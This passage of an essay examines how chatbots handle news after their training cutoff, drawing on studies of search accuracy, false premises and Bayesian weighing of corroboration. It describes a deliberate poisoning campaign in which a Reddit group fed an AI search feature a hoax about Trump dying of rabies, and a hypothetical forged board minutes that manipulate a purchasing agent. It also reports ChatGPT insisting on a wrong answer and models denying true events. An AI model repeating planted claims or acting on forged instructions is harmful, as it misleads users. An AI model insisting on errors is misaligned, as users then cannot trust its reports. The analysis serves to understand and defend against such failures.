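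The models also searched more often when a news question contained a time cue, such as "2025" or "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98% to 99% of the time with a cue and 77% to 82% of the time without one. Mistral's rate fell from 34% with a cue to 2% without one. A question like "Why did the United States capture Maduro?" has no time cue, so a model should consider whether the answer could have changed since its cutoff, however the question is worded.

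### How well chatbots answer when they do search

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on news that was only hours old. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected stories from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's stories into 150 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. The chatbots answered all 2,100 questions using their own search tools. The questions gave the current date, so the chatbots didn't have to guess it.

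Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The models' stated cutoffs were between 13 and 28 months before the test, so these scores depended heavily on search. When the researchers turned search off for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. This was still above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, because many questions were about people and disputes the models already knew and some options were easy to rule out.

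Many of the questions presupposed shocking events that had really happened, including a mass shooting in British Columbia that killed nine people. One was about the stage of the actor James Van Der Beek's cancer at diagnosis, and mentioned that he had just died at 48. Grok 4 searched, gave the right stage, and added that a recent source confirmed his death. ChatGPT and Perplexity could have handled the question about Maduro the same way.

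These scores are probably higher than users would see. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the answer options, and accuracy dropped from about 87% to about 70% without them. Search engines also index the BBC well, and news from smaller outlets is probably harder to find.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot hadn't found enough relevant material, and in another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject but with different details. Together, these search failures accounted for 71.5% of the errors. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it. All three models agreed on the cause of only about half of the errors, so these percentages are approximate.

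A chatbot can report its source accurately and still give a wrong answer. BBC Hindi had written that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 answered about 10%, a figure it found on a maritime website. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other services. For Hindi questions, they cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A model checking a surprising report from India should therefore search in the local language as well as in English.

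In 8.2% of the errors, the chatbot had found the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5.8% to 9.7% for the others. This fits the stories of Gemini 3 refusing to believe that it was 2025. But Gemini 3 Pro made few errors, so 21.2% of them comes to about 28 answers out of 2,100, or 1.3%. GPT-5 made more than twice as many errors, so it may have overridden its evidence about as often. Some overrides were very mild, such as replacing an article's rounded figure with a more exact one.

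Once these chatbots had searched, they rarely rejected what they found. But most of the questions were about small details, and there is less reason to reject an unfamiliar number than news that a government has fallen.

### Questions with a false detail

Suzgun and colleagues also tested what happens when the user has part of a news story wrong. Over four days, they altered one detail, such as who did something or when, in questions about real US and Canadian news, and put 100 of these questions to each of four chatbots. Each question had six answer options, including one such as "insufficient information" or "none of the above". The chatbots scored between 19% and 70% on the altered questions, compared with between 88% and 96% on ordinary ones.

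The researchers separately counted how often each chatbot pointed out or corrected the false detail in its reasoning, and treated every other case as accepting it. The table combines their figures with Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), in which two of the researchers summarize the study.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Accepted it | Chose the right answer |
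|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 20% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 22% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 64% | 19% |

Gemini 3 Pro noticed the most false details, but Grok 4 gave the most right answers. Claude noticed 78 false details but gave only 46 right answers, so it got at least 32 questions wrong despite noticing the false detail. Grok gave 70 right answers and noticed 59 false details, so it got at least 11 questions right without pointing out what was wrong with them.

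This is possible because detecting an error and finding the correct answer are separate tasks. One altered question asked what percentage of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from a different organisation. A chatbot could detect the wrong name and still choose 53% because it had found no other figure. Another could search for a Heritage Foundation figure, find none and choose "insufficient information" without detecting that the question named the wrong organisation. According to Suzgun and colleagues, Grok often succeeded because its search returned the correct facts, while Claude often failed to find them or chose a wrong option despite expressing doubt.

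In an ordinary conversation, Claude's mistakes might do less harm than its score suggests. A user who reads "that figure doesn't seem to come from the Heritage Foundation" has learned something useful, even if the rest of the answer is wrong. But all 100 questions in this test contained a false detail, so a chatbot that questioned every premise would have noticed all of them. The test couldn't measure how often the chatbots would doubt true details.

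These results, including GPT-5's 64%, also provide little evidence about how often models would believe dramatic inventions, such as a coup that never happened. When a question changes only a small detail of a real event, a search returns many genuine pages about that event, and they seem to confirm the whole question. An invented coup may be easier to detect because no genuine pages would describe it, or a model may find the hoax itself on several websites.

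### How a query can bring back its own assumption

Suzgun and colleagues think the chatbots often took the user's version of events as given and then looked for material that fit it. One altered question gave Jesse Jackson Jr.'s death at 84 as fact and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 cited pages about the son and gave the son's name. The pages were accurate, but a search for a birth name was unlikely to show that the question named the wrong man.

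The same thing can happen with any question that contains an assumption. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts "Where did fortune cookies originate?" with "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?" A model that turns the second question into a search query will probably get pages about Chinese provinces, and may never learn that the cookies' origin is disputed. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes this as a bias in how a model selects evidence, rather than in how it interprets evidence it already has.

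Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured the effect of a user's wrong guess using small collections of documents about fictional people. They asked models, for example, who had written a certain set of tables. In some runs the user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The wrong guess lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models and had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

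GPT-5.6 Luna lost 43.5 percentage points, mainly because its searches found a document with the right name 55.5 points less often than when the user made no guess. It tended to repeat the user's suggested name in its queries, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words, so documents supporting the wrong name came up first. Other models found the right document but still answered incorrectly. After opening a document that contradicted the user, MiniMax M2.5 still gave the user's wrong candidate as its answer 45% of the time. Real search engines do more than match words, so the effect on the web may be smaller.

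Telling a model to look for evidence against its leading theory helped most of the affected models. It raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23.0, and Luna improved too. But better queries don't help a model that can't weigh the documents it finds, and MiniMax became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened more contrary documents.

A neutral query names the people, the place and the date but leaves out the reported event. Its wording should not show whether the searcher believes the report.

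| What the user says | Query that assumes an answer | Neutral query |
|---|---|---|
| US troops captured Maduro. | why did US capture Maduro | Nicolás Maduro news 3 January 2026 |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. has died. | Jesse Jackson Jr. birth name | Jesse Jackson Jr. news February 2026 |
| The finance minister has resigned. | finance minister resignation hoax | finance minister news today |

The query in the last row is worded as if the report were false. A model that doubts the report and adds "hoax" to its query will tend to find articles about hoaxes, including old ones about other ministers, and may treat them as evidence that the report is false.

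Neutral wording matters because a search result is good evidence of an event only if the search would probably have turned out differently had the event not happened. Suppose a model thinks there is a one in three chance that the minister has resigned, searches for "finance minister resigns" and reads only the headlines. If she has resigned, there is a 95% chance that a headline will seem to confirm it. If she hasn't, there is still a 60% chance, because opponents have been demanding her resignation for months. Finding such a headline has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so it raises the probability to only 44%.

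Suppose the model searches for her name and today's date instead. The top stories have a 90% chance of reporting her resignation if she has resigned, and a 1% chance if she hasn't. Finding such a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90 and raises the probability that she has resigned to about 98%.

A neutral query can miss minor events. For example, a search for a small town's name and today's date may bring up only the weather. The model can then search for the specific event, but it should take into account that the wording of the query influenced which pages came up. It should also open more than the first result. When Xiao and Yu moved a document supporting the wrong answer from second place to first, nine of their ten models gave that answer more often, with increases of 8 to 66 percentage points. When they supplied the full text of all the evidence at once, the document's position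 had a detectable effect on only one model.

After opening a page, the model should check that it describes the same person, place and date as the user's report, and that it says the event has happened. An article headlined "Minister under pressure to resign" matches most of the words in a query about a minister's resignation, but it was probably written while the minister was still in office.

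## Counting confirmations and reading silence

When a search returns several pages that report the same event, the model has to judge how many separate confirmations they amount to. If the search returns none, it has to judge how surprising that would be if the event had happened.

### Multiplying independent reports

Reports are independent if their errors have no common cause. The model can then multiply the prior odds by each report's likelihood ratio. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and each report of it is ten times as probable if the event happened as if it didn't. Four independent reports would raise the event's probability to about 50%.

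| Independent reports | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 91% |

If four of the five reports are copies of the first, the probability stays near 1 in 1,000, as it was after the first report. The other four websites would have copied the story whether or not it was true.

Agreement alone doesn't show that reports were copied, since ten reporters who watch a bridge fall will all write that it fell. But if all ten instead relied on the same police spokesman, his mistake would produce ten false reports.

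The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied a similar problem in his 1785 essay on majority decisions. He considered voters who choose between two answers, are all equally likely to be right, and make errors independently. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin. With voters who are right 80% of the time, a vote of 12 to 10 gives odds of 16 to 1, the same as a vote of 2 to 0. Similarly, a denial cancels a confirmation of equal weight. In news the weights are rarely equal. For example, a retraction by the outlet that first published a story should cancel far more than one confirmation.

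Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, used the multiplication rule against Hume in *Chapter X. On Hume's Argument against Miracles* of his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*. He argued that if witnesses are independent and tell the truth more often than not, enough of them agreeing falsely would always be less likely than the miracle. He put the odds against a dead man returning to life at 200 billion to one. If each witness is wrong one time in 100, the chance that six are all wrong is one in a trillion, a fifth as likely as the miracle.

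The odds rule gives a similar answer. Each witness has a likelihood ratio of 99, and six of them together have a ratio of about 940 billion, so the posterior is about 82%. With five witnesses it would be under 5%. This calculation assumes that the witnesses' errors are independent, which isn't true of followers of the same preacher.

Even a small chance of a common error greatly weakens the evidence from multiple confirmations. Suppose that each of the five outlets in the table would certainly report a real event and has a 1 in 10 chance of reporting a false one. If their errors are independent, all five will report a false event one time in 100,000. Now add a 1 in 100 chance that a single hoax fools all of them. The combined ratio falls from 100,000 to about 100, and the probability of the event falls from 91% to 1%. Adding more outlets that could fall for the same hoax would not help, because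 the combined ratio can't rise above 100.

Treating social media posts as independent evidence can give absurd results. In late August 2025 a false rumour spread that Donald Trump had died. According to PolitiFact's *Donald Trump Died Rumor False misinformation*, the phrase "Trump is dead" appeared at least 5,616 times on four platforms in six days. One such post had 13.8 million views and offered no evidence. Suppose each post were only 1% more probable if he had died than if he hadn't. Multiplying 5,616 ratios of 1.01 would give more than a million billion billion to one in favour of his death.

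A second outlet that repeats a story can add evidence if it checks the story first. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that a follower who would repeat anything a guru said adds no weight to the guru's opinion, while a follower who would catch some of the guru's mistakes does. If a newspaper calls the ministry before it reprints a story, and so reprints 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, its version has a likelihood ratio of 3. This is much weaker evidence than an independent investigation would provide, but stronger than an unchecked copy.

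### When agreement makes the sources look better

So far each report has had a known ratio. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, 2003) and *Against Coherence* (Erik Olsson, 2005) examine agreement between sources whose reliability is unknown. An odd claim from one such source is usually evidence that the source is unreliable, as the previous sections showed for yes-or-no questions. But when two of these sources separately make the same odd claim, their agreement can be evidence that they are reliable.

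Suppose a factory has certainly exploded, and several towns are equally likely to be the site. A language model finds two anonymous accounts and assigns each a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable account always names the right town, and an unreliable one names a town at random. Both accounts name the same town.

| Possible towns | Probability after one account | After both agree | Trust in each account afterwards |
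|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 23% |
| 10 | 28% | 58% | 41% |
| 100 | 21% | 87% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 98% | 98% |

With 1,000 towns, the agreed answer is the most credible even though it was the least likely beforehand. Two accounts that name towns at random would match only once in 1,000 times, so a match strongly suggests that both knew the answer. With two towns, random accounts match half the time, so agreement is weak evidence. The probability that the agreed answer is correct is lowest in the row with ten towns, where the prior is already much lower than with two but chance agreement is still fairly common.

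This only works if the accounts are independent. If the second account copied the first, the probability with 1,000 towns stays at 20%, but a model that treated the accounts as independent would calculate 98%. The sources also need some chance of being reliable, because two sources that are certainly guessing can agree only by coincidence.

False answers also have to be spread over many possibilities, as in Laplace's example of the numbered tickets. Suppose that unreliable accounts name one notorious town 30% of the time because its factory has often been in the news. If both accounts name that town from 1,000 possible towns, the probability that they are right is only about 0.3%. The effect can also fail for yes-or-no questions. In the earlier example, a model had 80% trust in a source, the event had a prior of 1 in 500, and unreliable sources answered "yes" half the time. If two such sources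 independently say "yes", the probability of the event rises to only 14%, and trust in each source falls from 80% to 12%.

Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, also proved that no general measure of how well reports fit together can guarantee that a better-fitting set is more likely to be true. A model therefore can't treat a consistent story as true without considering how the consistency came about, because hoaxers who plan together also tell consistent stories.

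### The president who died of rabies

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vice President JD Vance had died of it shortly before him. Both men were alive. The claim came from Search Assist, a feature that shows a short AI-generated reply above the search results.

The answer appeared to have two sources. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), it cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies. The ABC report didn't mention Trump, but ABC's reputation made the answer look better supported than it was.

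That left WKNA49, and its story came from Reddit. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai, which started in January and had about 45,000 members by June, post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Their favourite claim was that Vance had died of rabies. They posted dozens of tributes and a fake message of mourning from Trump, and treated the death as real in the comments. Some complained that AI models were wrongly calling it satire.

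Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, quotes one of the posts, which gives Vance's dates as 2001 to 2026 and his age as 205. According to the post, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told Trump that a bite from Vance would make him immortal and give him superpowers, citing as evidence an article that Kennedy had written in red crayon on a restaurant colouring sheet at 14.

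Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes the WKNA49 version, which attributes the story to "sources familiar with the situation". That version keeps Kennedy's advice, the superpowers and the immortality, but the crayon and the colouring sheet have become "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". The rewrite kept the post's plot and replaced its jokes with the language of political reporting. A model that read only the WKNA49 version would have missed some of the best clues that the story was a joke.

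Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI, and suggests that the site's article made the Reddit story look corroborated. Tom's Guide, however, calls WKNA49 an official news channel. A real WKNA-TV broadcast on channel 49 in Charleston, West Virginia, until it went off the air in February 1955.

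Antipov (2026) reports in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* that another search engine, Brave, also repeated the claim that Vance had died. A user who tried both might have thought the second confirmed the first. Antipov points out that dozens of matching comments in an odd Reddit group look like an organised prank to a person, while a program may count them as agreeing signals.

DuckDuckGo fixed the answer, promised updates and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, partly excuses the company because its AI tools use models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. I think that excuse is weak, because DuckDuckGo decides what those models read and what to ask of them. It told users in 2025 that a Search Assist answer always links to one or two sources. That is far too few for a report of a president's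 death, though it may be enough for a museum's opening hours.

Several simple checks would have caught the mistake. Opening the ABC report would have cut the apparent confirmations from two to one. Comparing the WKNA49 article with the Reddit posts would have shown that the remaining confirmation had no independent basis. The false answer was still appearing on about 25 June, so a neutral search for Trump's name would have found him in news dated after 7 June. The model could also have looked for consequences. If the president and the vice president had both died, the Speaker of the House would have become president, and this would have been widely reported.

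The published example of the error came from the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he died. That assumption makes the mistake easier to understand, but a model has to handle such queries because people who have just read a hoax will write them.

### What it means to find nothing

The strongest evidence against the rabies story was the lack of credible news reports. News organisations worldwide would report the death of a US president within hours. Suppose a careful search a day later has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding no credible report if the event is real, and a 99% chance if it isn't. Finding none is then 990 times as likely if the event didn't happen. Even if earlier reports had raised the probability of the event to 90%, this result would lower it to less than 1%.

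Hoax pages don't count as coverage. A search for the rabies story returned results from WKNA49 and Reddit. On some subjects, every relevant link on the first page of results is false, and NPR counted this as a failure when Huo and colleagues tested search engines. The model should therefore decide which outlets would cover a real event and check whether they have.

Only a search can provide this kind of evidence about events after a model's cutoff, because what the model learned in training would be the same whether or not they happened, as with ChatGPT's memory of Maduro in office.

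The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now" is reasonable only if somebody would have discovered and reported the event, enough time has passed, and the report would have reached the person thinking it. Any of these conditions can fail. If police arrest the mayor of a small town, there may be an 80% chance that a reporter learns of it, a 70% chance that the reporter's story is then online by the evening, and a 50% chance that the model's search tool then finds it. Together these give only a 28% chance of finding a report, so the model would find nothing 72% of the time even though the arrest was real. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence against the arrest, with a likelihood ratio of less than 1.4 to 1.

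Time matters most for large events. The table uses invented figures for a report that a world leader has suddenly died. The model assigns the report a 50% probability of being true before it searches. As before, a search finds nothing 99% of the time if the report is false.

| Time since the reported death | Chance of finding nothing if it is real | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
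| 5 minutes | 90% | 48% |
| 30 minutes | 40% | 29% |
| 3 hours | 3% | 3% |
| 1 day | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a model searches five minutes after a reported event and finds nothing, it should barely change its estimate of whether the report is true, and it should search again later if the user is still there. It also needs the time of the reported event, which users often leave out.

Governments can lengthen these times. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, died on 17 December 2011, and the state announced his death two days later. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. In such cases, silence from the country's own press is weak evidence against a report. Sources outside the government's control are more useful, especially if they measure something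 it can't hide, such as radiation or air traffic.

The search tool may be at fault. If there is a 2% chance that it is returning only old pages, it will find nothing about a real event at least 2% of the time, and the weight of silence falls from 990 to 1 to about 47 to 1. Repeating the same search doesn't help, since a tool that has failed once will probably fail again. A better check is to search for something that must be there, such as today's weather or football results. If the tool can't find those either, its failure to find news about the president is not evidence that nothing happened.

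Many people misread two kinds of silence during the 2025 rumour that Trump had died. He had been noticeably absent from public events that week, and some people took this as a sign of his death. A man of 79 has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given week. If a living president drops out of sight like that in one week out of 20, the absence raises the probability of death to only about 2%. But dozens of journalists follow a president for a living, and none had reported his death. Even if the White House had a 1 in 50 chance of keeping such a secret for several days, the lack of reports would lower the probability to about 0.04%.

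People also shared online maps that supposedly showed closed roads near Walter Reed, the military hospital outside Washington that treats presidents. The Standard's *Trump dismisses 'fake news' after death, illness rumours go viral* notes that there were no credible reports of closures there. Drivers and local reporters would probably have noticed real closures, so the lack of reports counted against the maps. It counted much less against the claim that Trump was ill, because a hospital can treat a president without any road closures.

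### Signs of a shared origin

A model can group reports by where their information came from and count each origin once. The easiest sign of a shared origin is a named source. If eight articles all cite the same newspaper, they count as one report unless some add their own evidence.

News of DuckDuckGo's mistake is itself an example. Gizmodo (which published Dellinger's article), Jezebel and Tom's Guide all credit the technology site Futurism with the story, so their agreement adds little to Futurism's report. DuckDuckGo's response adds much more, because the company admitted the error and fixed it when it had every reason to deny the error if it could.

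Shared wording is another sign, though an imperfect one. Honest reporters often quote the same official statement, and a language model can reword a story so that no sentence matches the original. Shared mistakes and invented details survive rewording better. Scholars of old manuscripts have long used common errors to work out which scribe copied which text, since two scribes who both copy a line correctly could have had different originals. Suppose two news reports misspell a minister's name in the same unusual way, and a writer makes this slip one time in 1,000. Two independent writers would both make it one time in a million, but if one copied the other, the shared slip would appear one time in 1,000, so it counts 1,000 to 1 in favour of copying. The superpowers and Kennedy's youthful writings link WKNA49 to Reddit in the same way.

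Independent reports usually differ in small ways. One has a photograph from the other side of the street, another quotes a different witness, and the early casualty figures don't match. A model shouldn't treat these differences as a reason for doubt unless they are too large for honest error. If ten reports contain exactly the same facts and none has added anything after several hours, the model should suspect that nobody has done further reporting.

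A site's history can help too. A local news site with no articles from before this year, no named staff and no mention by other outlets in its region deserves little weight, whatever its name suggests. But a long history can mislead. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) is an investigation of Brown Brothers Media, a company that bought struggling but legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-generated articles, plagiarised material and invented writers. The company claimed 50 million page views a month. After the investigation, it stopped publishing, at least for the time being (Dupré and Christian, 2026, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*).

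A model that checked only the age of those sites would have trusted them for work that earlier owners did. It might also have counted several of them as separate confirmations, although one company controlled them all. A model should check who owns a site now and whether its recent reporters have any record of work elsewhere. If it can't find out, it should treat sites that publish the same unusual story in the same week as a single source.

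## Choosing what to say and do while unsure

A model often remains unsure after it has searched and counted its sources. In the earlier example of a pasted article about a captured president, the report had a 69% chance of being true. The model can't decide from that probability alone whether to discuss the capture, cancel the user's flight or sell her bonds, because each decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

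### The threshold for acting

Let p be the posterior probability that a report is true, A the harm of acting on it if it is false, and H the harm of holding back if it is true. The expected harm is (1 − p) × A from acting and p × H from holding back, so acting is better when p is greater than A/(A + H).

Suppose the user has a non-refundable ticket to the president's country, and cancelling it needlessly would be four times as bad as wrongly keeping it. She should cancel only if the probability that the report is true is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. At 69%, the expected harm is 0.31 × 4, or 1.24, if she cancels and 0.69 if she doesn't. She should therefore keep the ticket for now, even though the report is probably true.

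Other decisions have other thresholds. The harms in this table are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters.

| Possible step | Harm if the report is false | Harm of not doing it if the report is true | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what the capture would mean for visitors | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Cancel a refundable hotel booking | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Cancel a non-refundable flight | 4 | 1 | 80% |
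| Sell all her bonds from that country | 19 | 1 | 95% |

At 69%, the model should explain the consequences and suggest cancelling the hotel, but leave the flight and the bonds alone. This is consistent because all four decisions use the same belief, with different thresholds for acting on it. The model would be using the wrong threshold if it refused to discuss the capture until it was confident enough to risk her savings on it, or if it sold her bonds because it had already been discussing the capture.

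The user usually knows the harms better than the model does, including whether she can afford to lose the ticket, while the model may be better at estimating p. Similarly, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells its chatbot to give somebody considering a trade the facts she needs to decide, "rather than confident recommendations". OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the latest version as telling the model to warn people about a bad decision but let them make it.

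### Checking before acting

The formula covers only acting and holding back, but the model can often check first. Suppose a phone call to the airline or the embassy would settle the question about the flight, and the call itself has a harm of 0.1 on the same scale. The call is worthwhile whenever p is between 10% and 97.5%. Below 10%, keeping the ticket has an expected harm of less than 0.1, and above 97.5%, cancelling it has an expected harm of less than 0.1. The call is most valuable at 80%, where either choice would have an expected harm of 0.8. A model close to its threshold should therefore look for a way to check rather than try to refine its estimate.

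Churchill (2026), in *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, describes an easy check that confirmed a surprising report. His small company, Workloft, uses an AI model to pick out relevant news. On 29 August the model's output included a report that Anthropic had released a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory and factory equipment. A second stage of review flagged this as probably invented, partly because of an odd detail about a quantum computer's laser. Workloft opened Anthropic's page before building anything on either assumption, and found that both the release and the laser were real.

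An odd claim can have a low prior for good reasons, so Churchill goes too far in concluding that "this looks made up" reveals only the limits of a model's knowledge. But the flag also came with sound advice not to trust the item until its source had been opened, since opening one page was less trouble than wrongly believing or dismissing the item would have been.

A model needs less confidence in a report to take a step that can be undone, because that step does less harm if the report is false. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records a principle from September 2025 that models acting for users should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. For example, a model could prepare a bank transfer and leave a person to approve it. Waiting can also be irreversible, since someone who waits for confirmation of a flood warning may lose the only road out.

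Acting on a type of report can also make false reports of that type more common. Suppose a purchasing program receives minutes in which a company's board removes its spending limit. The chance that the board did this is 1 in 20, and if it did, the minutes would always reach the program. If it didn't, somebody would forge them one time in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000, and the probability that the board removed the limit rises to about 98%. Once people learn that the program obeys such minutes, forgeries might become 20 times as common. The same minutes would then have a likelihood ratio of 50, and the probability would be only about 72%.

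Asking a board member would be enough, provided the program uses an address it had before the minutes arrived. A phone number printed in the minutes wouldn't work, because a forger may have put it there. More official-looking minutes wouldn't help much either, since a forger can produce those too.

### Four ways to answer

A user might ask a model without a search tool whether to fix her mortgage rate today, now that the governor of the central bank has resigned. If the resignation happened, it was after the model's cutoff.

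**Flat denial.** The model could say that the governor hasn't resigned. It has no evidence from after its cutoff, so the statement would be a guess even if correct. If the guess is wrong, the user may ignore news that affects a large financial decision. ChatGPT and Perplexity made this mistake about Maduro.

The model could accept the report outright and tell the user that, with the governor gone, she should fix the rate now. This is convenient if the report is true. If it is false, she may count the model as a second source, although it only repeated what she said.

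The model could answer, "I cannot know, since this would be after my cutoff." This is honest and much better than a wrong denial, but it doesn't help with the mortgage. It also doesn't separate likely reports from unlikely ones, since the model could say the same about a routine resignation and a president's death from rabies. If the model has a search tool and hasn't used it, the answer is misleading.

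**A conditional answer.** The model can say what it doesn't know and still help on the user's premise. For example:

> "I can't confirm that the governor has resigned, because it would have happened after my training data ends and I can't search here. It's plausible, since governors sometimes leave early. If she has resigned, lenders may raise or lower their rates within days. It's worth asking your lender how long it will hold today's offer, whether or not the news is true. If it is true, the central bank's website should have a statement."

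This reply gives a rough idea of how likely the report is, suggests a step that is useful whether or not the report is true, and says where to check. ChatGPT could have answered Wired's question about Maduro similarly, even without searching. US prosecutors had charged him with drug trafficking in 2020, well before its training cutoff, and those charges were an obvious thing to mention when asked why the United States would capture him.

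A model that gives a conditional answer may later drop the condition. After four more questions, it may be discussing a reported resignation as fact. Detailed advice can also make a false premise seem more likely. If a user has read that a regulator has withdrawn her heart medicine, telling her "if so, stop taking it" could be dangerous. The model should tell her to speak to a pharmacist or doctor before she changes anything, and then discuss the possible withdrawal.

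Flat answers are still best when the evidence is strong. Suppose a conditional answer has a harm of 1 because it is longer and less clear, accepting a false report has a harm of 10, denying a true one has a harm of 20, and correct flat answers do no harm. Accepting a report is then better than giving a conditional answer when the probability p that it is true is above 90%, and denying it is better when p is below 5%. After a careful search had found no credible coverage of Trump's supposed death from rabies, the probability that he had died was below 1%, so the model should have said that he hadn't.

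### Telling a correct user that she has been misled

Some denials go further and suggest that the user has fallen for misinformation. That can't be more probable than the report being false. In the pasted article example, there was a 31% chance that the report wasn't true, but only a 17% chance that the user was sincere and had fallen for a hoax or a mistake, since the article might also have been fiction or a test.

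If the user is right, telling her she was misled does extra harm. She may stop trusting the newspaper that informed her correctly, or doubt her own ability to judge the news. If she later learns the model was wrong, she may ignore its warning about a real hoax.

The harm from a model's mistaken denial depends on how easily the user can check it. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter "e" in a word and then insisted that it was right. Anyone watching could count the letters. But someone who has heard about fighting in her parents' city may have no quick way to check, and a confident denial could persuade her not to phone them.

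In its instructions for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude to treat people "without making negative assumptions about their judgement or abilities" and to avoid reinforcing beliefs that seem to come from a loss of contact with reality. Anthropic adds that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as such a loss. Without that exception, a model could mistake a user's accurate account of a coup for a symptom of illness.

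Some users have been misled, and a model should tell them so, even if it feels impolite. It should give its evidence and talk about the story, not the person. If the model says "This story began as a joke on Reddit, and Trump has appeared in public since," the user learns what is wrong and can check it. Saying "You may have been misled by sensational headlines" doesn't explain the error or give her anything to check, and the model usually doesn't know where she heard the news.

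### What developers tell their models

In its instructions for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic asks for something close to "I cannot know", as it does in the Opus 5 prompt. Under these instructions, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" events after its cutoff that it can't verify. If a user asks who holds an office now, it gives the latest name it knows, says it may be outdated and suggests a web search. It mentions its cutoff only when relevant.

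Anthropic also tells Claude to answer as a highly informed person in June 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. The comparison helps because she would expect the other person to know things she didn't. She wouldn't believe every story, but she also wouldn't insist that nothing had happened since June.

These instructions cover only part of Claude's use. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on, so outsiders can't see what it tells Claude about weighing search results against memory. Updates to these instructions also don't apply to programs that other developers build on Claude.

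Developers can tell a model about particular events, as Anthropic did when it suspended two models in June. In the notice, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic warns Claude that "things may have developed since" and tells it to look for newer information when it can search. Both are sensible because a notice in a system prompt goes out of date too.

xAI has given its Grok models very different information. Prompts for earlier versions said that Grok's knowledge was "continuously updated", with "no strict knowledge cutoff". A product with a search tool can find today's news, but the model's parametric knowledge still ends somewhere, as the tests of Grok 4 by Pęzik and colleagues showed. A model that believes it has no cutoff may treat a gap in its memory as evidence that an event didn't happen, which makes false denials more likely.

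Published prompts may also differ from the ones in use. In July 2025 Willison criticised xAI for updating its public collection of prompts by hand. The collection's published history didn't contain a line that had been blamed for a series of antisemitic replies from Grok.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that this includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the document.

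According to OpenAI, an earlier update, on 18 August, clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A report of an event after a model's cutoff may be unsupported until the model has looked for evidence, but the model has no grounds to call it false just because it is new.

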